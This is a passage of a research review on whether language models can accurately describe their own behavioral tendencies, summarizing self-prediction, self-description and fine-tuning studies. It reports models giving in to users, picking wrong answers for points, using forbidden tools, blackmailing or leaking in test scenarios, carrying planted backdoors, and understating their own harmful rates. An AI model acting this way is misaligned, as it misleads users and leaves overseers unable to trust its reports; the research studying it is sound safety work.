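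Much of the overlap arises because the models gave similar answers. All 14 most often said they explicitly admit their mistakes, but this was the most common behavior of only one of them, and the average rate was 22.9%. In 91.4% of answers, models said they ask the user questions both before and after the first substantive answer, but they did this 15.9% of the time. A bias toward flattering answers can't fully explain these results, because models also said in 75.7% of answers that they present a first result without any visible check, which is unflattering and was fairly accurate (59.6%).

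Using the same questionnaire, Song and colleagues also compared the distribution of a model's ten answers to each question with the distribution of its behavior, again on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.479 for the model's own behavior and 0.476 for that of other models, while answers chosen at random would have scored 0.581. Random answers do well because they are spread out, as behavior is, whereas the questionnaire asks for the single most typical behavior. A model with perfect self-knowledge would give the same answer ten times, and would score just 0.6 if it behaved that way in 60% of cases. A score below that of random answers therefore doesn't show that a model's self-knowledge is worse than chance. The comparison between a model's own behavior and that of other models is still informative, and it again shows almost no difference.

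Song and colleagues also tested whether four open-weight models had self-knowledge that their multiple-choice answers didn't reveal. They measured how probable each full description was as a continuation of the question, without showing any options. The most probable description matched the model's most common behavior on 28.3% of the axes, compared with 45.7% for the same models' questionnaire answers. This result gives no sign of hidden self-knowledge, but it is weak evidence because it depended heavily on how the researchers corrected for the length of the descriptions.

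### Can a self-description reproduce a model's choices?

Multiple-choice options give little detail, and a model might convey more about itself in its own words. The Quine test by Babu and colleagues, named after programs that print their own code, has one model read another's description of itself, then checks whether the reader makes the same choices as the model that wrote it.

The choices came from 110 questions with two options each, on subjects such as ethics, culture and the governance of AI. One asks whether a headline should give a memorable rounded figure or the exact one. The researchers kept only questions on which at least five of six models preferred the same option in either order. Each model then answered every question several times, which gives a probability of choosing the first option: p for one model and q for the other. For each question, they computed the Jensen–Shannon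 divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

JSD = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the choice in bits. The fidelity score, F, is 1 minus the average divergence. Two models that always choose opposite options have a fidelity of 0. If one always chooses the first option and the other chooses it half the time, the divergence is 0.31 and the fidelity is 0.69.

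Fidelity is high even between strangers. Without any description, pairs of different models averaged about 0.89, and two runs of the same model 0.979, so a description had less than a tenth of the scale in which to make a difference. What matters is the transfer gain:

gain = F(author, reader with description) − F(author, reader without it)

Ten models from nine labs wrote descriptions of about 100, 500 and 2,000 words. The 500-word versions lowered average fidelity from 0.892 to 0.875 across 20 pairs of author and reader. Ten pairs got significantly worse and one got better. Longer descriptions didn't help, and neither did telling the author what the description was for or telling the reader to answer exactly as the entity described would. Babu and colleagues could rule out an average fidelity gain of 0.01 or more from any kind of self-description they placed in the system prompt, for these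 models and texts.

Descriptions by observers did no better. In one group of three models, the third model read a list of the author's choices on 90 other questions and described the system that had made them. With this description, the reader's fidelity fell from 0.863 to 0.739. Fidelity was almost the same (0.747) when the author wrote the description from the same list without being told that the choices were its own. The 90 questions probably caused much of the loss, because the models' choices on them often changed with the order of the options. With more stable questions, the loss from the author's descriptions shrank to 0.031, and the author still had no clear advantage.

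This comparison comes close to a recognition test, although nobody asked the models whose choices were on the list. A model that recognized the anonymous list as its own could also have used whatever else it knew about itself. The lack of an advantage suggests that the models didn't recognize their choices, had nothing useful to add, or followed the instruction to use only the list.

Two controls show that the readers could follow a text when it contained the information they needed. When they were given a list of the author's answers to the 110 questions themselves, fidelity reached 0.955 to 0.960 in three separate groups of models. In the other control, the experiment with assigned policies, self-descriptions raised the match by 0.185. The models describing themselves in that experiment had a policy in their prompts, and their behavior had also moved far from normal, which left more room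 for improvement. A recognition test that uses assigned personas could therefore overstate how well models describe or recognize their ordinary tendencies.

### Why a poor script can still identify its subject

Self-descriptions could still identify the models that wrote them despite the failed transfer, because identifying a model can take less information than reproducing its choices. Picking one model out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, the equivalent of three or four yes-or-no answers. Recording one model's preferred option on each of 110 questions can take up to 110 bits, though fewer in practice because models often agree. For example, "rarely asks clarifying questions" could pick out one assistant from four but be of no help in choosing between two headlines.

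Gemma 4 31B wrote one of the descriptions as a prompt for another system, and instructed that system to say that it has no preferences. A fresh copy of Gemma given this prompt often declined to choose, so the description failed as a script. But a reader who knew how the ten models talk about preferences might still have found the instruction a useful clue to which model wrote it.

A description may also leave a reader's choices close to the author's without identifying the author, as when a bland description suits most assistants and the models were similar to begin with. Babu and colleagues tested in two ways whether descriptions had an effect specific to their author. Readers ended up closer to an author after reading that author's description than after reading a third model's, but only by 0.006. When the researchers compared two candidate authors, the reader had moved further toward the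 true one in 46 of 96 cases, where guessing would give 48. The descriptions thus had little author-specific effect on choices, but these results don't show whether a reader could have named the author if asked.

The experiment offers some practical lessons for recognition tests. A description based on a record of behavior can be no better than the record. Small details of format can also create a false result. In one version, Babu and colleagues listed examples of an author's choices and always put the chosen option first. Readers picked up the pattern and chose the first option 62.7% of the time, up from 49.5%, which made the examples look more harmful than they were. Reading another model's self-description disturbs a model's choices about as much as reading its own, so testers should measure behavior before showing the model any descriptions.

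Babu and colleagues have published 198 model-written descriptions, so a direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could remove names, have a third model reword the texts to hide each writer's style, and ask each model to pick out the descriptions it wrote. The AGENTHABIT profiles would be even better for this test, because they summarize what models did instead of what they said about themselves. The other models should also try to identify each model's descriptions from the same set, as outside observers.

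## Whether self-descriptions are about the model or about AI assistants in general

In the AGENTHABIT questionnaire, models' answers about themselves fit other models' behavior almost as well as their own. Blandfort and Pawar tested this more widely, using nine behavioral evaluations, twelve model entries from six labs and fifteen methods of predicting how a model will behave. They found that asking a model about itself predicted its behavior no better than asking it the same question about AI agents in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering.

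### How the test works

Six of the evaluations cover accuracy on exam questions, giving in when a user disputes a correct answer, picking a wrong exam answer because it earns more points, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying under pressure, and using forbidden tools under pressure. In a simulation where the model serves airline customers, one evaluation counts forbidden changes to bookings and another counts transfers to a human agent. The ninth uses scenarios from Anthropic in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

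Six of the twelve entries are small or mid-size models. The other six are three frontier models from mid-2026 (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with reasoning on and off.

The test of giving in to users, known as sycophancy, shows how the method works. For Llama 3.3 70B, the steps were:

1. The researchers divide the situations into conditions. Here, each condition is one subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects.
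2. They measure a rate for each condition. Llama answers 20 questions on the subject, and a scripted user then insists that a different option is right. The rate is the share of its correct answers that Llama abandons.
3. They ask for a predicted rate. Llama reads a description of the situation and says in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.
4. They calculate the correlation between predicted and measured rates across 23 subjects that they had set aside for the final test.

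The correlation measures whether a model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, regardless of how often it gives in overall. Llama predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. The correlation is undefined for constant predictions, so Blandfort and Pawar score them as 0. When Llama could see the exact questions and the user's objections, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its actual rates. The other models' average rates, which the researchers could compute without querying Llama, had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's actual rates.

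Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of how often Llama gives in on a subject, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation a perfect predictor would be expected to reach. They simulate measuring the rates twice and calculate the reliability, which is how well the two sets of results agree. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8, and a correlation of 0.2 would be a quarter of that ceiling. They drop any combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5.

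The researchers chose the wording of their questions on one part of the data and wrote down 13 predictions before scoring the rest, which they did only once. The main results therefore can't come from trying many analyses on the final data and keeping the best. Nine predictions were correct, one was partly correct and three were wrong.

### How much there was to know

To see how much self-knowledge each evaluation could reveal, Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's rates with the average rates of the other models. If r is the correlation between the two and c is the noise ceiling, they estimate the model-specific share of the reliable variation as

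1 − (r / c)²

For example, a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9 would give a share of 0.56. The table shows the approximate share for six evaluations, along with how well different answers predicted a model's behavior when the models could see the exact test items.

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
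|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Wrong answers for points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Forbidden tools | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Airline: transfers to a human | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Airline: forbidden changes | 0.97 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |

Models find the same exam subjects hard, so almost nothing about exam accuracy was specific to each model, and the 0.43 is little evidence of self-knowledge. Demographic bias is a much better test because about three-quarters of the variation was model-specific and the models could see everything that defined the situation. Even there, their answers about themselves did no better than their answers about AI agents in general.

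In the two airline evaluations, the question about the model itself did better than the generic-agent question by 0.20. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the other models' answers about themselves did at least about as well, and each correlation rests on only seven conditions. The small number of conditions also makes the share of 0.97 a rough estimate.

### Whose behavior the answers fit

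The averages over all nine evaluations show the same pattern:

| What the model sees | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models, asked about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the items helps the model recognize descriptions of its behavior, but asking about the model itself rather than a generic agent does not. With the exact items, the difference between the self question and the generic-agent question was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any advantage of the self question is probably very small.

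The 0.35 in the last column is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks. It comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels out some of their errors, so it could beat a model's own answers even if the model knew something about itself. The self-advantage is a fairer measure because it uses the same model's answers both times. It was only 0.02, with average correlations of 0.27 for the model's own behavior and 0.25 for other models' behavior. The generic-agent question gave a similar advantage even though it named no model.

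Blandfort and Pawar call this comparison identity transfer. In one of several versions they ran, six smaller models predicted how each of the six, identified by name, would do in different exam subjects. The average correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.16 when a model made predictions for its own name and 0.15 when it made them for another model's. The other five models all predicted Llama 3.3's results better (0.29 to 0.50) than Llama 3.3 did (0.07).

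When the six models could see the exam questions, the figures were 0.41 for predictions under their own name and 0.21 for predictions about other models. This gap is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's predictions about another model fit its own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). A model apparently starts working on a question when it reads it, and how hard it finds the question then influences its prediction about any model. In the final test, the self-advantage on exam accuracy was only 0.03.

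A third version used records of measured behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 had made better use of these records than the models described in them (0.28 against 0.19), but it might simply be a better reader. The researchers therefore had each of the six models read its own record and those of the other five. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own record and 0.25 for the others, so knowing whose record it was gave the models no advantage.

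Another possible objection is that a model that reads a situation addressed to "you" may imagine its own response even when the final question is about AI agents in general. Its answers to the general question would then reflect self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by rewriting the text in the third person and changing only the subject of the final question. From a description alone, the models scored 0.07 when asked about themselves and 0.06 when asked about agents in general. With the exact items, they scored 0.37 and 0.38. The exact items still addressed the model directly, so the second comparison doesn't fully rule out that the models imagined their own responses. The description-only comparison doesn't have this problem, and it is closer to a lineup, where models have to work from third-person text.

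### Why comparisons do better than direct questions

Models scored higher when they chose which of two situations would bring out a behavior more (0.22) than when they answered direct questions (0.04). This may be because comparisons are easier or because they don't require the model to give an incriminating number. The evaluation with forbidden tools fits the second explanation. Every model denied that it would ever use a forbidden tool, so direct self-reports scored 0, but the models scored 0.21 when they had to choose between two situations.

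The extra accuracy of comparisons may not come from self-knowledge. Like comparisons, the question about AI agents in general doesn't require the model to incriminate itself, and it also did better than the direct question. Blandfort and Pawar therefore suspect that both methods draw on knowledge about assistants in general. None of their fifteen methods asks for a comparison about AI agents in general, which would have tested this directly. Once the models could see the exact items, comparisons had no advantage over estimates (0.22 against 0.24).

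If models knew their own tendencies but avoided admitting them, a more private way of asking might help. Survey researchers use list experiments for this. Some respondents see a list of harmless behaviors, others see the same list with a sensitive one added, and each says how many apply to them, but not which. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates how common the sensitive behavior is.

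Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations, with 100 runs for each situation. The correlation with behavior was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10. They also tried asking in slang and assuring the model that other models do such things all the time. This worked well for Llama 4 Maverick on the forbidden-tools evaluation (0.47), but not for the other models they tried. A model may sometimes hide what it knows, but this doesn't explain the general failure.

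### The flattering shift

Asking a model about itself changes its estimates but does not make them more accurate for that model. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, models that saw only a description gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave higher estimates for themselves than for a generic agent, so they were not simply choosing low numbers whenever the question was about them.

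Models' answers about themselves are sometimes both more flattering and more accurate than their answers about generic agents. From a description alone, models overestimated how often generic agents would choose wrong answers to earn points, by 31 percentage points compared with the models' own measured behavior. Their estimates for themselves were only 2 points too low. Across all nine evaluations, self-reports were too low by 19 points on average and generic answers by 7. The average size of the errors, regardless of direction, was about the same, at 25 points for self-reports and 27 for generic answers. Asking about generic agents thus removes much of the bias but doesn't make a typical estimate much more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparison.

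The wording of the answers suggests one reason for the shift. A model often responds to a question about what "you" would do by stating a policy, such as "I would not", and giving a rate of exactly zero, but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. Changing only the subject of the final question reduced the share of answers that were exactly zero from 72% to 49%. Some of these zero answers may be sincere statements of what the model is supposed to do, but they are poor predictions of what it does.

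More explicit questions can make a model's denials worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% on the evaluation about exam points. After being told that the rate counted cases where it picked a wrong answer for more points, it predicted 0%.

### Larger models

Frontier models did not describe themselves measurably better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation for direct self-reports was 0.02 higher for frontier models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Blandfort and Pawar had expected to rule out an advantage of 0.05 or more but could not. Across the twelve entries, exam accuracy correlated with self-report accuracy at 0.48. With so few models, this could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12), but a larger study might find a real trend.

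There is better evidence that the observed improvements did not come from self-knowledge. When frontier models were given the exact items, their predictions matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as they matched the frontier models' own behavior. Reasoning improved these predictions for two of the three frontier models, but it also improved answers to the generic-agent question. The models seem to have become better at working out how an assistant would respond to an item.

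### Comparing models instead of situations

Blandfort and Pawar mostly tested whether a model knows in which situations it behaves a certain way. In a lineup, the model also has to know how it differs from other models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this more directly. The 25 models answered each of 300 questions about typical assistant behavior, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, 30 times. From the answers, Contreras derived five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then responded to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same traits.

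Across models, the average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The correlation was higher for verbosity (0.40), but with 25 models its interval includes zero. People and AI judges agreed fairly well (0.51), so the differences between models were visible to others. For guardedness, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings was −0.14, even though people rated this trait most consistently. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

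For responsiveness, self-reports matched the AI judges (0.53) much better than they matched people (0.18), although the judges and the people broadly agreed with each other. This is one result from a small sample, but it is a reason to check some labels by hand when a model does the labeling, as in AGENTHABIT. Otherwise, a self-description might seem accurate because it and the model's label reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

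### What the negative result leaves open

Blandfort and Pawar found a small signal that shared behavior doesn't explain. They calculated a partial correlation, which measures how well a model's predictions match its behavior after removing what the other models' average behavior can explain. With the exact items, the correlation was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20. Most of the signal came from demographic bias (0.15) and sycophancy (0.21). It could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also reflect a good general understanding of the items that the models' average behavior doesn't capture. For direct self-reports, the correlation was 0.04, and its interval includes zero.

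On sycophancy, some models rated themselves strongest on the subjects where they gave in most. Even backwards answers like these can contain information about a model's behavior, which becomes usable when the answers are reversed. When the researchers used other subjects to decide whether to reverse a model's answers, the correlation for comparisons with exact items rose from 0.23 to 0.35 in the development data.

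The agentic evaluations, where a model uses tools over many steps, are a weaker test of self-knowledge. The models saw only how each task began and had to predict what they would do many steps later, after users and tools had responded. Their poor predictions may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting the conversation. This matters because one of these evaluations had the largest model-specific share. In the blackmail scenarios, observing the model in newly written situations predicted its behavior best (0.56, compared with 0.19 for direct self-reports), but this method did poorly on most other evaluations.

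Correlation also can't measure whether a model knows about a habit that never varies. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never took the harmful action in the blackmail scenarios, so the researchers had to drop these cases, even though a prediction of 0% would have been exactly right. A lineup could include such a habit, because a model that never does something may differ from others that sometimes do.

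These models may also have behaved well because they recognized that they were being tested, and the study's controls can't detect this. If so, the measured rates don't show how the models would behave in ordinary use, and a self-report could look wrong even if it described ordinary use accurately.

What counts as model-specific depends on which models are compared. If the researchers had added more close relatives of a model, more of its behavior would have counted as shared. This affects the estimate of how much model-specific behavior there was to know about. It has less effect on the comparison between the self question and the generic-agent question, which uses the same model for both.

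### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models to predict their own answers. They measured how often four models answered yes to groups of similar questions, then fine-tuned each model on its own results. In training, the model read some example questions and had to state how many of 100 such questions it would answer yes to.

The score was the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behavior when doing so requires answering "yes" than when it requires answering "no". This gap varies between models far more than the overall rate of "yes" answers does, so general knowledge of assistants is little help in predicting it.

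All four models became much better at predicting their own gap on new categories of questions, but the training also changed the gap. Llama 3.3 70B's gap moved by about 27 percentage points, and the trained model partly described its behavior from before the training. Gemma 4 31B's gap moved by only 5 points, and the correlation between its predictions and its behavior rose from 0.76 to about 0.95.

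Self-reports about demographic bias also improved, but in three of the four models this was partly because training had made their behavior more typical and so easier to predict from other models. After subtracting this effect, gains of about 0.07 to 0.29 remained. Self-reports about exam accuracy and sycophancy did not improve consistently, so what the models had learned about themselves was narrow.

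Training a model to describe its own behavior can change that behavior, but this is not always a serious problem. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) trained three open-weight models to answer questions about their own behavior, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. Recomputing the correct answers as the models changed during training made no significant difference. The training changed the models relatively little. Together with Gemma's small shift in the other study, this suggests that the problem depends on how much training alters behavior.

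All three models improved, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. In a comparison of Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, models did have an advantage in predicting themselves when they estimated how likely an edit was to change an answer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for a similar advantage with unexpected behaviors, many of which they found by running models on real user conversations. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

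Researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the results of many edits like this, using data about either the model itself or the other model. Each model learned to predict the other as accurately as the other learned to predict itself. The models seem to have learned from the training data, without help from privileged access to themselves.

### Single responses and general tendencies

The evidence for self-knowledge is better when a model only has to predict one response. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, things such as a particular word of their next response or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Across the tasks, models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021), without having been trained to do so.

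This result doesn't conflict with the failures described above, because the model is given the actual prompt and can begin to process it. The result also doesn't have to involve introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey discusses a rival explanation for earlier results of this kind, that models predict similar models well and every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than other models, but not that this shows explicit awareness of their own processing.

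In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar used a training method from Binder and colleagues to teach four models to predict properties of their next response to a given prompt. All four got better at this, but their general self-reports improved little or not at all. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new categories of behavior rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation for its direct self-reports across the other evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

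They offer a hypothesis for why the gains were so narrow. When a model reads a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to connect this information to a prediction. But no single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces the next piece of text) represents a rate across many situations. The rate exists only in the weights, as the model's way of responding to each situation when it arises. Training could then only teach the model a fact to look up, such as "83 out of 100 for questions of this kind".

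Blandfort and Pawar's experiments were all behavioral, so they don't show what the models represent internally. They suggest training a simple classifier on an open-weight model's internal activity while it answers, to see whether the classifier can predict how often the model behaves in a given way. If it could, the information would be present and the model would just be failing to report it. Betley and colleagues' work already counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, because the habits their fine-tuned models could describe were also tendencies across many situations.

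## Models trained to have a known tendency

Researchers can't be sure what descriptions of an ordinary model were in its training data, so they can instead fine-tune a model to behave in some new way and then ask it what it does. They know the right answer because they chose the behavior, and the model can't have read about it in a review or documentation. If they choose the behavior at random, the model also can't guess it from how assistants usually behave. In many of these experiments, models describe themselves fairly well. The main doubt is whether fine-tuning teaches a model the description along with the behavior.

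### Risky choices and insecure code

The best-known experiments are in *Tell me about yourself*, which Betley and colleagues published in January 2025. They trained a model to prefer risky options, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. The training data showed the choices without calling them risky. When asked afterwards about its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries, the model answered "Risk-seeking". Another model, trained on insecure programs, could state that its code was insecure. In a third setting, models learned a game of steering a user into saying a secret word, and the researchers then asked the models which word they wanted the user to say.

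*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeated the three experiments with open-weight models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models described the planted behavior in 100% of answers about risk and 82% of answers about code. For the game, the figures were 72% when the secret word was "ring" and 68% when it was "spring". Several questions about code and risk offered only two options, so a guess would be right half the time. The game results are harder to get by guessing, because some questions asked for a definition of the word or a film with the word in its title.

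A model trained on risky choices might start calling everyone risk-seeking, and so describe itself correctly only by accident. Betley and colleagues therefore also trained models to behave differently as different personas. The models could describe each persona's behavior without mixing them up, so they had learned more than a general tendency to talk about risk. The sample questions from Bozoukov and colleagues ask only about "you", so their percentages don't rule out that the models would describe anyone the same way.

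Betley and colleagues also planted backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not say what the trigger was. This result may not be robust. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks only when it saw a trigger. The trained model did this almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model when asked about the backdoor.

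### Choosing between two descriptions

Researchers later trained models to have a broader tendency. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, often makes it harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B this way, each on different harmful data. They then showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly safe and one clearly harmful, and asked which one it more closely resembled. They used 150 pairs of descriptions and varied the order.

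They also asked each copy 350 questions ten times and recorded how often at least one of the ten responses was harmful.

| Training data | Chose the harmful description | Questions with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice (three copies) | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

All six copies came from the same original model, so public text about Qwen can't explain why they chose different descriptions. Their behavior doesn't explain it either. The copy trained on security advice didn't choose the harmful description, even though it gave harmful responses at least as often as the three copies that chose it. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, but less sharply.

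A choice between two descriptions can also miss a partial change. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the original model rated itself 0.04, while the three copies that always chose the safe description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41. A lineup should therefore include ratings as well as a choice.

Even the three copies that chose correctly may not have recognized their own behavior. When the copy trained on financial advice had to pick its own response from a pair, it was right 99% of the time if its response was harmful, but no more often than chance if its response was harmless. It mostly chose the harmful response, whether or not it had written it. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had given these copies a malicious persona, and that a model playing a malicious assistant will call itself malicious without consulting its internal states. The descriptions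 were also crude, such as one of a harmful system that considered gender equality unnecessary. Three differently trained copies chose the same kind of description, so the test shows whether a model identifies as harmful but not whether it could tell itself from another harmful model.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff had earlier obtained a more encouraging result with GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They made the models harmful by training them on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code. They rated the most harmful of ten responses to each question and put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

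| Models | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any fine-tuning, the models' average harmfulness was 0.07. Across 15 original, harmful and retrained models, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking models about themselves could usefully supplement other safety checks. But the retrained trivia models' self-ratings fell much further than their harmfulness, mainly because the two smaller models kept giving harmful responses. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked.

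The researchers also concede that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned. They asked each model only about itself, so a model that had come to see all AI systems as harmful could have given the same answers.

### Reporting numerical weights

"Risk-seeking" and "harmful" are broad labels that a model could get right with very little information. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more precise. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute i has a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character prefers the option with the higher total

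w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where xᵢ is the option's normalized value on that attribute. Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense is no help.

The experiment had three steps:

1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the data.
2. They gave the models new choices and used logistic regression to estimate which weights the models were actually using. These had a correlation of 0.84 (GPT-4o) and 0.87 (mini) with the intended weights.
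3. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices.

The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with these same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned something they could report as numbers, and they had not inferred it from general knowledge or from observing their own choices.

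Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. In a related approach, *Introspection Adapters* trains one set of added parameters to make many models state their planted behaviors.

However, the weights belong to Macbeth and the other characters. A model that reports them correctly shows that it knows how it will choose when it plays Macbeth, which is different from knowing how it behaves as the Assistant. The skill may well carry over, but this experiment is closer than the others to a test of knowledge about fictional people.

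Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models and followed them through training. All sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its new weights. After 1,000 training steps, the choices of a tuned version of this model had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, while its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By step 3,000 these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything. They had selected the training settings partly because those settings produced accurate reports, so the result doesn't show how common this improvement is.

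A model can thus have a tendency long before it can describe it. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. The 32-billion-parameter model's early reports were much better when it could reason before answering. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model asked for an immediate answer may fail to use knowledge it has.

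### Predicting one answer at a time

In *Looking Inward*, first posted in October 2024, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers. In a typical question, a model had to predict the second character of what it would write if asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would write "Togo", the right answer is "o". In other questions, it had to predict whether a number it gave would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

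Binder and colleagues fine-tuned language models, each on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and tested them on new kinds of prompts. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. After it, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o.

They also trained each model on the other's records. GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

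Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. But Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the two models also differ in other ways, such as training data or built-in biases. These differences might make each model better at learning its own patterns from the examples, which would produce the advantage in both directions without any introspection.

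A second result is harder to explain this way. The self-trained models could predict how likely their various answers were, although their training examples contained only the most likely one. In one task with lists of animals, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training on itself, while the model trained on Llama's records had an average error of 21.3 points.

Binder and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on planted tendencies. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training included no questions about how the model would answer hypothetical prompts. On prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that relied only on memorized facts about itself should have continued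 to predict its old answers, so the predictions probably depended at least partly on how the model would currently respond.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then works out the property it was asked about. This would also explain why the models could not predict how long a response would be, whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would name the main character of a story. No model can work out a whole story internally before it answers a one-word question. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behavior, was right 76.5%.

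Simulation would be of limited use in a lineup. To check the description "this assistant rarely asks clarifying questions", a model would have to imagine many requests and count how often it would ask one. It might manage this with a long written chain of reasoning, but these experiments did not allow any.

### A single added vector

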